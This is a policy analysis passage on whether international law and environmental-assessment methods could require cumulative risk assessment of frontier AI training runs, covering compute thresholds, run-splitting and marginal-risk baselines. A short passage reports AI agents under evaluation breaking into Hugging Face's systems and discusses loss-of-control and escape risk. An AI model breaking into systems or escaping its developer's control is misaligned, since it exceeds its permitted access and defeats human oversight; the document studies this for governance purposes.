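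Another difficulty is whether a state's human rights duties extend to people abroad. The Covenant protects people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The ICJ confirmed that the Covenant can apply abroad when a state exercises jurisdiction there, but declined to specify when a state does so (paragraphs 394–402). Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which held that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities that it effectively controls. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024, when it rejected a claim by young Portuguese people over other countries' emissions.

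The geographical problem does not arise for a state's own residents. The United States owes its residents protection from threats to life, including any that come from a model trained in California. Enforcing that duty is harder. Many human rights bodies can already hear complaints, which Druzin and colleagues count as an advantage, but the United States does not accept individual complaints under the Covenant, and China has signed but not ratified it. Most of the leading developers are in those two countries, so complaints are most likely to be heard against countries where few large training runs take place.

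If the obligation applies to AI, it supports assessing developers together, because the state owes protection to the resident, who faces the combined risk from all five runs in the example. But the right to life does not prescribe a method of assessment, and a court might accept ordinary testing of each model as sufficient.

### How the evidence compares

Even if a court accepted one of these routes, it would have much less evidence about AI training than the ICJ had about the climate. The ICJ set a "stringent" standard of care partly because the IPCC, whose first assessment dates from 1990, had "indisputably established" the risk (paragraphs 137–138). The ICJ could also refer to an agreed limit. Under the Paris Agreement, national plans must together be capable of holding warming to 1.5°C, so an assessor can compare a project's emissions with what that goal still allows.

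AI has two comparable scientific projects, both young. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and first appeared in full in January 2025. It reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has a wider remit that includes AI's effects on health, jobs and democracy. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also pointed out that governments need evidence to act but may get clear evidence too late.

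In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, says that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is a much weaker claim than the IPCC's finding that greenhouse gases are already doing serious damage.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had more concrete evidence in September 2026. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had combined "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel warned that a local failure could spread across borders. It did not predict a severe loss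 of control or treat the uncertainty as evidence that humans will keep control.

The panel's latest brief covers what countries need to benefit from AI, according to *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a UN Innovation Network notice dated 20 November 2026. The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027.

The UN's AI panel does not yet have the IPCC's authority. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies need both scientific independence and political support. Oweke says they wither if they lose the balance between the two.

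In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. This could matter in law because a state's duty concerns the conduct of developers under its control, so a court would need findings about what developers do as well as what AI systems can do. Salvaggio concedes that at one point in its report, the panel attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions.

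Governments agreed on the 1.5°C goal, informed by scientists, and more research alone will not produce an equivalent for AI. No group of governments has agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable, so an assessor who estimated the total risk would still have no common limit to compare it with.

Climate damage builds up over decades, which gave scientists time to measure it before courts ruled. Tran points out that catastrophic harm from AI could also build up slowly, but could instead come suddenly, for instance through a cyber-attack or an AI-enabled weapon that escalates a conflict. Tran also regards the probability and severity of AI risks as indeterminate. A regulator who waited for the kind of evidence the ICJ had might therefore wait too long, but acting earlier would mean relying on much weaker evidence.

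The case for assessment is stronger for AI in one respect. The coal-fired station emits one part in 8,000 of the world's fossil carbon dioxide. The example run is one of only five comparable runs, so if each carried the same risk, its share would be 20 per cent, which the developer could not dismiss as negligible. The ICJ needed its cumulative reasoning to deal with sources that are insignificant alone, which a large training run might not be. A joint assessment would also be far easier to organise among a handful of developers than among all the world's emitters.

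Carbon dioxide emissions are hard to assess project by project because each project's share is tiny, although assessors know the total fairly well. A single AI training run may account for a large share, but nobody knows the total.

### What precaution can do about weak evidence

Under paragraph 294 of the ICJ opinion, a diligent state may not disregard plausible indications of risk, and the panel's account of the Hugging Face break-in would probably count as one. The ICJ also said in paragraph 283 that states must "actively pursue the scientific information" they need to judge how likely and how serious a harm is. If these rules applied to AI, weak evidence would be a reason to investigate further. An assessment is one way to investigate, and it costs much less than stopping a training run, so it fits the Rio Declaration's emphasis on cost-effective measures.

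But precaution cannot create the underlying duty. The ICJ treated it as part of the diligence that states owe in preventing environmental harm, so anyone who invokes it for AI must first show that states owe diligence there too. Druzin and colleagues try to avoid this step by treating precaution as a general principle of international law, which the ICJ did not do, though they acknowledge that its exact legal contours remain in dispute.

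Precaution also leaves open how much a government must do. Under a strong interpretation, which Druzin and colleagues support, developers would bear the burden of proof and would have to understand a product's dangers before putting it on the market. A weaker interpretation allows governments to regulate before the evidence is conclusive but does not require them to.

Druzin and colleagues quote McGinnis, one of the critics who object that AI's benefits are certain while the existential risk is not. They respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle who nevertheless accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability.

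That is a good reason to act, but it doesn't help a regulator choose between a month's delay, stronger security and a refusal. If the probabilities are unknown, almost any of these could be called precautionary. The regulator would do better to decide in advance which test results or incidents will lead to which measures.

### A new treaty or national law

A treaty could settle most of these questions by defining the harm, the training runs it covers and the method of assessment. But states are not obliged to conclude one. Even for climate change, the ICJ required only good-faith efforts to arrive at appropriate forms of collective action (paragraph 304).

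The Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI in 2024, and Druzin and colleagues call it the first binding treaty on AI risks. It requires parties to consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. But that provision concerns uses that a party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, not the combined effects of training.

Tran looks at other models, including the rules on nuclear accidents, which use strict liability and shared funds to help compensate victims. These rules could complement prior assessment, but they deal mainly with what happens after an accident. Tran is cautious about the chances of any binding agreement while governments treat AI as an arms race.

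National law is the most practical route because it doesn't depend on an international duty. A parliament could require an assessment of every large training run that also covers the other runs planned around the world, simply because it finds the ICJ's method sensible.

If the law also applied to imported models, a foreign government might challenge it as a trade barrier. Even the weaker interpretation of precaution would help defend the law. In the *Asbestos* case of 2001, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority view among scientists. National law would still leave a large gap, because a government can demand information only from developers subject to its law. For other training runs, it would depend on what foreign companies and governments choose to disclose.

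### What is law, what is arguable and what needs agreement

As of December 2026, a state's duty to prevent climate damage covers the emissions of AI data centres, like those of any other source. A very large data centre running on fossil fuels probably needs its own environmental impact assessment, though the ICJ did not say how large. An environment ministry can rely directly on the ICJ's opinion for this.

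States arguably must also protect people from foreseeable AI threats to life and, in doing so, consider the combined risk that developers create. The human rights argument is the stronger one because the duty to protect life already exists and only its application to AI is new. *Corfu Channel* might apply to a government that knew of a planned attack from its territory and did nothing, but it hardly extends to the effects of racing to develop AI.

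No established rule of international law requires a state to assess what a training run adds to racing, capability diffusion or aggregate risk. Creating one would take a treaty, or a general practice that states accept as law. States would also have to agree on any limit on the total risk. Until then, a regulator who wants such an assessment should rely on powers under national law, and can cite the ICJ opinion for the method, but not as the source of an obligation to assess.

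## Deciding which training runs are assessed, and by what procedure

A regulator could assess each training run separately or use one general procedure for all of the country's frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable models of the day. It could also combine the two and reserve individual studies for the most significant runs, as paragraph 298 of the ICJ opinion suggests for greenhouse gas emissions. No AI law yet prescribes any of these procedures for the combined risks of training runs.

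### Separate studies, a general procedure or both

If the regulator orders five separate studies, one for the example run and one for each of the other four, every assessor has to find out what four competing companies are planning. Those companies have good commercial reasons not to answer. The first assessor will have to guess at their plans, and although the fifth will know more, the other four runs may have started by then.

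The advantage of a separate study is that an assessor looks closely at the run itself. The assessor can ask where the developer will store the finished model, who has access to it, and when during the hundred days engineers will pause to test it. These questions can lead to cheap improvements.

Under a general procedure, the regulator collects all five plans in confidence and adds them up once. This supplies the missing information, but because the regulator works from summaries, it would probably not notice that one developer's servers are badly protected.

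Environmental assessors use the term "tiering" for combining a general assessment with studies of individual runs. The general assessment covers the questions common to all the runs, such as how many are coming and how developers are likely to react to one another. Each individual study takes those answers as given and covers one run. Tiering usually fails when each level leaves a hard question to the other. For example, the general assessment might leave out theft of a model because security differs between companies, while the individual studies leave it out as a problem for the whole industry. The regulator can prevent this by deciding at the outset which level must cover which question.

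For AI, tiering seems the best choice. Five individual studies are affordable, and none of them could produce a reliable total alone.

### Strategic environmental assessment

Strategic environmental assessment is the established form of a general procedure. A public authority studies the likely effects of a plan or programme before adopting it. The main treaty on it is a protocol that European and neighbouring governments adopted in Kyiv in 2003, which came into force in 2010. Neither the United States nor China is a party.

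Under the Kyiv Protocol, an authority preparing a plan, such as a national energy plan, consults the environmental and health authorities about what to study. It then writes a report on the plan's likely effects, the reasonable alternatives, and how the environment would develop without the plan. The public and any other countries that the plan may affect can comment. The authority must take due account of the report and the comments, explain how it did so, and monitor the plan's effects afterwards.

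An assessor using this procedure can count the combined emissions of several coal-fired stations, which the assessor of a single station cannot do. If an energy plan provides for ten stations that each emit 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, one report will give the total of 50 million tonnes, and it will appear while the government can still choose five stations and more wind power. By the time an individual station reaches its own EIA, the developer has usually settled on the fuel and the site.

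A strategic assessment misses detail, and it is only possible when there is a plan to assess. The Protocol covers plans and programmes that the law requires and a public authority prepares or adopts. If ten companies separately decide to build power stations, there may be no such plan, and most AI training also results from companies' separate decisions.

The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). Environmental groups wanted one impact statement for coal development across the Northern Great Plains. The Court refused to require one because the government had no plan for the region. But it said that when several proposals with a combined effect on a region are pending together before an agency, the agency must consider their consequences together. Developers do not need permission from any American agency to train a model, so five training runs within a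 year would not be pending proposals, although they would otherwise fit the description well.

A regulator would therefore have to create something to assess, most simply by requiring developers to give notice of large runs and compiling the notices into a yearly programme of expected training. Governments also have their own plans that affect AI training, such as subsidies for data centres or a national computing centre, and could assess those in the ordinary way. Even then, the Protocol covers effects on the environment and health, so a study of racing between developers could use its method but would have no legal force under it.

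Another difficulty is that a strategic assessment can easily take a year, while the example run takes a hundred days. The regulator would need to update the general assessment regularly, perhaps every quarter, instead of writing a new one each time.

### The thresholds now in law

Lawmakers have so far selected AI models mainly by compute, the number of operations used to train them. The EU AI Act, which has the lowest threshold, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", roughly a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, then assess and reduce the risks.

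A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to fulfil these duties. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter criticised the threshold in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but expected hundreds of models to pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or add tests of capability. The Commission can change the threshold without amending the Act, so an assessor should check which figure is in force.

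Three American states use a threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the enacted text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, according to the amended text on the State Senate website. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports the same figure for Illinois. Skadden says the New York law also requires more than $100 million in compute costs, but the amended definition has no such condition.

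| Law | Operations | Who must assess catastrophic or systemic risk | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Providers of such models on the EU market | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
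| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and outside audits from 2028 |

The dates for California come from Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and those for Illinois from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York has already opened its register of large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

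Under the revenue test, a new company with rich investors and few customers could carry out a run as large as the example run and still owe no risk assessment in any of the three states. New York's first version would have covered such a company. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, that version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. Legislators replaced this test with the revenue test to match California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The earlier test was better for a cumulative assessment, because a company's revenue has little to do with the risk of its next model.

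The American rules may soon change again. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but asked California to strengthen the law after OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

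### Whether the required assessments look beyond one model

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessment of "catastrophic risks from the frontier model" by the time it releases the model. A catastrophic risk is a risk that the developer's model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model need only contribute, so the harm can have other causes, but it must arise from "a single incident" in which a model does one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

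This definition leaves out most cumulative harm. Suppose five models each make online theft a little easier, and criminals steal $3 billion in a hundred thousand small thefts. No single incident comes near $1 billion, so none of the five developers would have to assess the risk. A rival's decision to drop a month of safety tests would not count either, since it is the act of a company, not a model. New York's definition uses almost the same wording.

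The states will still collect some of the information needed for a combined assessment. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York will require the same. From 2028, New York's AI office must also report each year on safety incidents and anything else it considers relevant to frontier model safety. The office could include a combined assessment in that report without a new law, though it would have to protect developers' confidential information.

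One state could do this for much of the industry. Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws as a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway. The New York law covers models developed elsewhere but deployed in the state, though it would not reach a foreign developer that keeps its model out of New York.

The EU Code comes closer to a cumulative assessment. Its basic unit is again the single model, since a company that signs it must assess the systemic risks "stemming from the model". When a signatory decides whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, this means the overall risk of that model and not of the industry. But several provisions require signatories to consider other developers:

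- They must gather information that does not depend on their own model. The Code suggests studying the capabilities of competing models and forecasting trends in compute and efficiency.
- They must consider whether a risk could set off other risks, and whether their model could collude or come into conflict with other AI systems.
- Under Measure 7.5, they must tell the EU's AI Office whether the model materially changes "the systemic risk landscape", for example through a new design that makes training much cheaper.

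Measure 7.5 is the closest that current AI rules come to a duty to report a run's wider effects. If the developer of the example run found a way to train an equally capable model at half the cost, that discovery could matter more than the model itself, and the AI Office would learn of it. But the Code does not require anyone to combine the information from different companies. In one place, it lets a developer do less because of what others have released, since a model needs no special protection against theft if a more capable one is already free to download. Whether that is the right comparison depends on which baseline is chosen.

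Both systems are poorly timed for assessing a run in advance. Signatories of the Code must complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market, but during development they need only run lighter tests at chosen points. In California, the public summary can appear on the day of release. New York forbids large developers to develop a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts. Adding a list of planned training runs to the form would be a small change and would give the state much of what it needs for a yearly programme.

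A regulator would find it hard to add the existing assessments together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), notes that the EU and California rules largely leave the method of assessment undefined. The Code requires "state of the art" methods, though experts do not agree on which methods those are, and it accepts results in many forms. One company may rate a risk as "moderate", another may call it "unlikely" but "high impact", and a third may give a probability of 1 per cent. A general procedure would first have to prescribe a common form for the results.

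### What makes a run particularly significant

The ICJ did not define "particularly significant", and a regulator would need criteria that people can apply before a run begins. Compute is the easiest to apply because the developer has to reserve the chips in advance and outsiders can check the figure against electricity use. California's legislature similarly told the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that companies can apply before training. But compute measures the effort put into a model, and two runs that use the same amount of compute can produce models with very different abilities.

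Expected capability is a more relevant criterion. Signatories of the EU Code must define levels of dangerous capability and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of their models has reached. A regulator could require an individual study whenever the estimated date falls within the planned run. But the developer makes the estimate and has an interest in a late date. Comparing the estimates from all five developers would help expose implausible dates.

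A plan to release the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, should also count in deciding whether a run is assessed. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall them or repair a safeguard that fails, so even a fairly small run can have significant effects. Developers often decide on release late, so the regulator should ask about it before training and again before release. If a developer has not ruled out release, the assessor should treat it as possible.

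A run's position at the frontier matters mainly because competitors pay attention to the leader. A regulator could define the frontier relatively, for instance as any run that uses at least a tenth as many operations as the largest known run. Such a rule keeps the number of studies manageable as runs grow and would have answered the objection to the EU's fixed figure. But it should not be the only criterion, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous after the leading models have improved, and a purely relative rule would eventually stop covering it. California's legislature likewise found that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

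The two existing thresholds could define the tiers. Developers would register every run above 10²⁵ operations for the general assessment, and runs above 10²⁶ would also need an individual study. Below 10²⁶, a new level of dangerous capability or a plan to release the weights could also trigger a study. The chairs' warning about hundreds of models is much less serious here, because developers would only fill in a form for most of them.

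### Screening the example run

The example run uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 50 times the EU threshold and five times the American one. Its 58,000 chips would pass 10²⁵ operations after two days and 10²⁶ after twenty. The developer would have to notify the European Commission if it planned to sell the model in the EU. It would also have to produce a risk assessment in California if its revenue exceeded $500 million.

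Under the two-tier proposal, the run's compute alone is enough to require an individual study. The run is also at the frontier, since nobody in the example plans a much larger one. The screening officer doesn't need to know whether the model will have a new dangerous capability, but should record the developer's estimate so the assessor can test it.

The other four runs are comparable, so they need individual studies for the same reasons. The general assessment should cover all five, which total about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, and should be ready before the first study ends. If some of the developers are abroad, the regulator will have to include their runs using public information, with a wide margin of error.

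### Splitting runs and gains in efficiency

Any numerical threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. This is a long-standing problem in environmental law. Ireland required an assessment for peat extraction only above 50 hectares, and no peat project had undergone one, although small-scale extraction had become industrial and bogs were steadily disappearing. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland, holding that a state may not set thresholds by size alone and ignore the cumulative effect of projects. In 2008, in a case about Madrid's ring road, the Court added that a developer cannot avoid the EU's assessment rules by splitting a project into parts.

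The developer of the example run could try to split it into six successive stages of about 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations, each below the American threshold and each continuing from the model the previous stage produced. SB 53 and the RAISE Act prevent this by adding the operations used in the original training to those used in any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer.

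The rule works less well when two companies are involved. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and releases its weights, and an unconnected company trains it further with another 2 × 10²⁵. The result, at 1.1 × 10²⁶, seems to be a frontier model. But both laws define a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. Neither company fits that definition, so nobody would owe the duties. This could happen without any intent to evade the laws, since building on released models is normal practice.

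A developer could also split the work in parallel by training six specialist models separately and selling them as one product, with software that sends each question to the right specialist. The state laws count operations separately for each model and have no clear rule for adding the six counts together. New York's former $100 million test added up a developer's spending, but it would not have solved this because it counted only models that were already above the threshold.

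Distillation is harder still, because a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. An early New York State Senate version of the RAISE bill expressly covered models made this way, but the amended definition does not mention them.

A better rule would add up all the computing that contributes to one model or product, including the training of any earlier model the developer builds on, the production of synthetic training data, and work by affiliated companies or partners. Runs that the same group starts within, say, a year would count as one unless the developer showed that they were unrelated. The developer would bear the burden of proof because only it knows why the training was split into separate runs.

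Taken literally, this rule would cover a university that spends a few hours adapting a very large free model, so it needs a minimum contribution. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a rough test under which someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A third would be too high for the two companies above, because the second added only 22 per cent. A tenth would cover that case and still exempt the university.

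No rule for adding runs together can deal with gains in efficiency, because the developer really does use less compute. If better methods halved the operations needed for a given ability every year, a developer could match the example run's model with about 6 × 10²⁵ operations after three years, which is below the American threshold, and with fewer than 10²⁵ after six. Developers can also get more out of a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and a count of training operations does not include that compute.

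Lowering the thresholds every year would keep up with gains in training efficiency but would bring in many harmless models. A better approach is to keep compute as a first filter and rely increasingly on capability. A regulator could ask developers to test every model above a low compute threshold for a short list of dangerous abilities, and require a full study of any model that shows one of them. A small, efficient model may not be tested until training has finished, so the regulator would have to accept a study before release instead of before the run.

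## Choosing the baseline and the other activities to count

To study the example run, an assessor has to compare a world with the new model to a world without it, and can describe the second world in several ways. Suppose the finished model could help people with little training to make a dangerous pathogen. With the tools of 2021, 1 in 100 of those who tried would succeed. With today's best models 6 in 100 would, and with the new model 7 in 100. Measured from 2021, the success rate rises by six percentage points, which most assessors would call a serious danger. Measured from today, it rises by one point. If the assessor also assumes that the other four developers will soon release equally capable models, the example run adds nothing.

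The arithmetic is right in all three cases. The developer will prefer the last figure, so the regulator should set the baseline before anyone sees the test results.

### Past, present and foreseeable activities

The 2023 agreement on the biodiversity of the high seas, usually called the BBNJ Agreement, came into force in January 2026 and defines cumulative impacts in a way that an AI regulator could borrow. Article 1 describes them as the "combined and incremental impacts resulting from different activities", including known past and present activities and reasonably foreseeable ones. They can also result from "the repetition of similar activities over time", and they include the consequences of climate change and ocean acidification. An assessor therefore can't assume that the sea would be healthy without the project under study.

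The agreement has no legal force for AI, but its wording on repetition is a fairly good description of a developer that releases a slightly stronger model every three months.

Environmental assessors start from whatever may suffer the harm, such as an estuary, and list the activities that affect it. Future projects are the most disputed. Official advice for large infrastructure projects in England sorts future projects into three tiers by certainty. The first tier contains projects that are under construction, have permission or have applied for it. The second contains projects whose developer has submitted a scoping report but has not yet applied for permission, and the third contains projects that appear only in development plans and similar documents. American courts have asked whether an effect is likely enough that a person of ordinary prudence would take it into account. By that test,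 if a company has trained a new frontier model every year, its next training run is foreseeable even if the company has announced nothing.

A list for AI training would differ from one for an estuary in two ways. First, a developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, which takes the model off the list unless someone has stolen a copy, but a model whose weights have been downloaded stays on the list permanently. Second, a power company has to apply for permits, which puts its projects on the public record years ahead, whereas an AI developer may disclose a training run only when it releases the model.

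Many assessors use the present state of the environment as the baseline because they can measure it, but this treats the damage from past activities as normal. Imagine that each of twenty projects drains 3 per cent of what remains of a 1,000-hectare marsh. Every assessor reports a loss of 3 per cent, yet only 544 hectares are left after the last project. If they had kept the original 1,000 hectares as the baseline, the tenth assessor would have reported a combined loss of 26 per cent, with half the projects still to come. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar error among researchers, who tended to regard the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the natural level.

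### Why developers measure marginal risk

Most leading AI developers now use marginal risk, the risk one model adds to a stated baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), mature safety-critical industries mostly check whether a system meets a predefined limit, within a fixed baseline. AI developers use several baselines, including human performance, the world at an earlier date, their own previous models and competitors' models.

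Measuring marginal risk makes sense because catastrophes are so rare that nobody has the data to say how likely a given model is to cause one. It is much easier to give one group of volunteers a model, give another group only the internet, and compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about AI systems that replace an existing process. The true error rates of the old and new systems are often unknown because outcomes arrive late or cost too much to establish, so the difference between the two rates may be all that anyone can measure.

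Marginal risk also separates what a model changes from what would have happened without it. Criminals broke into hospital computers long before language models existed, so it would be wrong to attribute all such attacks to the example run. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing problem, provided that assessors state the increase in absolute terms. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

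The method is less useful where AI itself creates the danger. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review to estimate the risk without language models, then adds the effect of the models. That first step has no real equivalent for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because the risk did not exist before AI systems did.

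European transport regulation offers a precedent for marginal comparisons. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. This precedent supports marginal comparisons in AI less than it seems to, because it permits no increase in danger, while AI developers usually allow themselves a small one. Also, a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas older AI models often stay in use alongside the new one.

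### How small increases add up

Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two types of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which type they use. With a post-AI baseline, the risk each model adds may look acceptable while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Chen and Alaga want developers to state their baseline, to be more open about the factors behind a risk, and to be ready to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it is too high. Stating the baseline takes almost no effort, but a single developer can reduce only its own part of the aggregate risk.

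The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, called this problem "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum also objected to a standard fixed at one date, because it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and because it ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. It left the choice open and suggested that the industry harmonise its practice.

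An invented example shows how quickly the risk could grow. On 1 January, with the models then in use, the chance of a serious AI accident within a year is 2 per cent. A regulator allows each new release to raise that chance by up to one percentage point over the latest models. Five developers each make four releases during the year, and every release uses the full allowance, so the chance reaches 22 per cent by the end of the year.

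| Releases so far | Annual chance of a serious accident | Rise over the latest models | Rise since 1 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 5 | 7% | 1 point | 5 points |
| 10 | 12% | 1 point | 10 points |
| 20 | 22% | 1 point | 20 points |

All twenty releases pass, and the risk in December is eleven times what it was in January, even though each developer can truthfully report that none of its models added more than one point.

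The rule permits an increase of at most twenty points, and the real increase could be much smaller. Some releases would add nothing, a new model might displace a riskier one, and both defenders and attackers can use better models. But the regulator would not learn which of these had happened, because nobody measures the change since January.

A relative limit can allow more risk in the long run than a fixed one. If each release could raise the risk by a tenth of its current level, the first would add only 0.2 points, and the rule would look five times stricter. But after twenty releases the chance of an accident would be 13 per cent, and after forty about 90 per cent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of compounding, saying that using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk". It accepts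 that comparing a new model with others on the market is useful, but objects to relying on that comparison alone, especially for open-weight models.

If the regulator had also capped the year's total rise at five points, the sixth release would have failed, though it was no more dangerous than any of the first five. This would be unfair to whoever released sixth, and it would encourage developers to release early. It would be better to divide up the allowance before the year begins.

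### Using a competitor's weaker safeguards as the baseline

Some developers reserve the right to relax their own safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The most thorough study of this practice is *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London. It covers the thirteen safety frameworks that AI organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

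The six policies differ a good deal. Amazon asked whether a model gives material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include competitors' models. Microsoft named freely downloadable models among the tools it compares with. Neither company explicitly linked a competitor's weak safeguards to its own. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did, as did Anthropic in the policy it had before its 2026 revision.

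Under Meta's test, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If five similar models could each help someone make a pathogen, none would be critical under a strict application of this test, because that person could use any of the other four instead.

Such clauses rest on the idea that a company's expensive safeguards may protect nobody if a terrorist can already get help from a competitor's unprotected model. Williams and colleagues grant that this is intuitive, then set out what a company would have to establish before acting on it. It must first know that the competitor's model has the dangerous ability, which it may not know even about its own models. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the relevant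 threshold. The company must then show that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, although competitors keep some of them secret and outsiders can't detect all of them by using the model.

Finally, it must show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions:

- Criminals know about the competitor's unprotected model. Williams and colleagues rate this as questionable, since information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public.
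- Criminals can switch to it easily. This is also questionable, because a downloadable model may need hardware and skills that a commercial chatbot does not.
- Two unprotected models are no more useful to a criminal than one. They consider this unlikely, because models have different strengths and a criminal can combine them.

The argument is weaker for accidents. If one company drops the safeguards that prevent its chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice, and a second company with as many users does the same in response, about twice as many people are exposed. This doesn't depend on any assumption about criminals. Williams and colleagues note that two models, each with a 1 per cent chance of loss of control, could double the probability compared with one model. If the chances are independent, the combined probability is 1.99 per cent. Escaped models might also make each other more dangerous.

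These objections are convincing for accidents and loss of control, but for misuse their strength depends on the case. When a famous model is free to download and easy to run, the first two conditions may well hold. The EU Code's narrower exemption from theft protection is easier to defend than the general clauses, since a thief gains little by stealing a model inferior to a free one. The free model may still be harmful, and it still belongs in the total.

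Williams and colleagues also argue that standards could erode even if every company judged these conditions correctly. The least careful developer would set the standard for the industry, and others might quickly lower theirs to match. Alternatively, many small relaxations could accumulate without anyone noticing. Williams and colleagues cite no case in which a company has lowered its safeguards under such a clause, so this is a forecast about incentives. It is plausible because safeguards are costly and the companies making the comparison would save the money.

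### What has changed since the GovAI brief

The competitor clauses at Google DeepMind and OpenAI have largely survived, although both companies also use fixed baselines for some purposes.

In September 2025, shortly before the brief appeared, Google DeepMind removed its broadest clause, which had said that the company's adoption of the safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which made that change, still let the company consider other public models when deciding whether a misuse risk was acceptable. Version 3.1 (2026) keeps that allowance almost word for word. It says that if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

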